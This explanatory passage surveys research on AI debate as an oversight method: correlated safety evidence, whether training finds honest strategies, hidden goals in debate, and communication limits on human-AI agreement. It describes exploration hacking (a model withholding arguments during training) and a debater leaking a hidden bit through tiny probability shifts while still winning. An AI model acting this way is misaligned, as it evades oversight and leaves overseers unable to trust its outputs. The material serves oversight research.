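On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The last pair did better, but both the helper and the judge were different, so the runs don't show how large a gap between helper and judge is safe. In separate tests on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These tests had no opposing debater, so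 they don't show whether one would have helped.

### Are the pieces of evidence independent?

Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault in an AI system. If they miss faults independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption and miss the same faults, the chance is still 20%. In that second case, a reviewer who initially gave a fault a 50% chance should lower that to one in six after all ten tests pass, not to about one in 10 million.

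Debate doesn't automatically correct this. Alice can truthfully report that the system passed each test, so Bob gains nothing by disputing any of the results. The mistake is about how much the ten results prove together, and the judge may have no reliable way to assess that. Revised prover-estimator debate lets Bob say that some subclaims are likely to fail together, but someone still has to know how closely related the tests are.

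Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss this problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers plans to have AI agents do safety research. They expect the agents' mistakes to be more alike than those of human researchers, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Training would also tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Even if every result is correct, a safety assessment that combines the results could be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate and recursive reward modeling may not work for such research because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

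Researchers could measure some of the overlap by planting faults in test systems and recording which tests miss the same faults, but they would not find blind spots that the planted faults don't cover.

### Does training find the honest strategy?

The main theorem about prover-estimator debate is that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every Stackelberg equilibrium. Whether training reaches such an equilibrium depends on the training method, and the theorem does not cover this.

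Training usually changes a model in small steps, so it can settle on a strategy that no small change would improve. Suppose Alice has learned to defend wrong answers with vague claims. If she makes a few of these claims precise, Bob refutes them and her score falls. She would score higher if she switched to honest, precise arguments throughout, but small steps might never get her to that strategy. Her scores would stop improving, just as they would at a true equilibrium.

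Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training would find the right strategy. An algorithm can find a Stackelberg equilibrium in polynomial time when a game is small enough to list every strategy in a table, but a debate has too many possible arguments to list. Training may also take too long if a model has to turn its learned intuitions into enormous written arguments. A model might also withhold its best arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out.

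Debaters that have reached an equilibrium may still do worse on new kinds of tasks. The safety case therefore has the company continue training while the agent is in use. If one decision can cost at most ρ, the company retrains the agent every k decisions, and a share ε′ of errors remains even at equilibrium, then the total loss over T decisions is at most on the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term comes from adjusting to new tasks. Its average over all T decisions shrinks as T grows, because √T grows more slowly than T. The second term comes from errors that debate never corrects, and its average stays at ρε′ however long training continues. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be so large that the bound would offer no protection.

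### Is it enough that the honest side wins?

Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is, but she can choose evidence that also leads the judge to blame poor maintenance, even though the cause is not part of the question. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue study debaters who pursue a hidden goal of this kind while still winning as often as they should, which the paper calls task-admissible latent optimisation.

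In one version of doubly efficient debate, Alice states the probability of each answer and Bob has to tolerate small errors. Alice can use this tolerance to reveal a hidden bit Q, which is either +1 or −1. At every step she adds ΔQ to her honest estimate, where Δ is a small positive number, so her probabilities are all slightly too high if Q is +1 and all slightly too low if Q is −1.

If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's accuracy setting, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the chance that the program itself answers "yes". Yet over T steps, the information about Q that reaches the judge is at least a constant times

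h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h measures how uncertain Q was to begin with. This result assumes that the true probability at every step is between 1% and 99%. Information builds up because the shifts change the expected number of "yes" entries in the record by ΔT, while chance makes that number vary by only about √T. The signal stands out once ΔT is larger than √T, or in other words once Δ²T is above 1.

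For programs with K = 1, d is 150, so Alice can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Ignoring constant factors, the debate would need nearly 6 million steps to reveal Q clearly. The theorem is about how much information the record contains, not whether anyone notices it or changes their mind. A person would be unlikely to spot such small shifts, but a program that analysed the whole record could.

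Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as her error at a single step. When her claim is true, Alice still wins at least 60% of the time if she gives honest estimates, but less than 1% of the time if she shifts them all by 1/(d√W) or more. W must be greater than 256 to catch any of the shifts that the original protocol was guaranteed to tolerate. A larger W catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more probabilities to check.

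The theorem covers only a constant shift. Alice could instead raise some probabilities and lower others in a prearranged pattern, keeping her average error close to zero. Holland and colleagues present the remedy as a first step and recommend evaluating what a debate's record reveals as well as whether its verdict is right. Developers could also limit who sees the record, shorten debates or have Alice report less precise probabilities, but they would need to check how each change affects the verdicts.

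### Do the judge and the helper agree on what is good?

The debate theorems start from a fixed oracle that defines what counts as a good answer. In practice, people disagree about this, and an AI system has to learn it from them. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication it takes for everyone to agree.

In his model, N people and AI systems consider M tasks. Each task has D possible situations and a function that scores each situation from 0 to 1. The participants start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, and each has some private information. They announce the scores they expect and revise their beliefs after hearing from the others. They count as agreeing, even if they are all wrong, when any two participants' expected scores differ by at most ε on every task, except with a small probability δ.

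Nayebi proves that in some cases, every possible protocol needs at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however intelligent and cooperative the participants are. With 10 tasks, 100 participants and ε = 1%, this is about 660,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a megabyte, if we ignore the constant factor. The cost becomes unmanageable if the number of tasks is enormous, for example if every possible situation needs its own standard.

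For a narrower class of protocols, he proves a stronger bound of

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the participants' initial beliefs are. In these protocols, the participants first work out a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way, and no single bit can change anyone's beliefs too sharply. If each situation is described by 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. With ν = 0.1, the same 10 tasks and 100 participants would need about 10^13 bits, or more than a terabyte. Each additional fact would double that.

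Agreement is always possible in this model, and Nayebi gives a procedure that reaches it. He concludes that people should settle on a short list of goals for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values.

The bounds describe the worst cases, and a model trained on human writing may start with beliefs much closer to people's. A commenter on *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this work, noted that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10^15 bits, so some of the necessary information may be easy to obtain. Nayebi holds that the bound still applies, since the model has to acquire those bits at some stage. Both points can be right, because training text could easily supply 10^13 bits yet lack the particular bits that determine what the model's overseers want.
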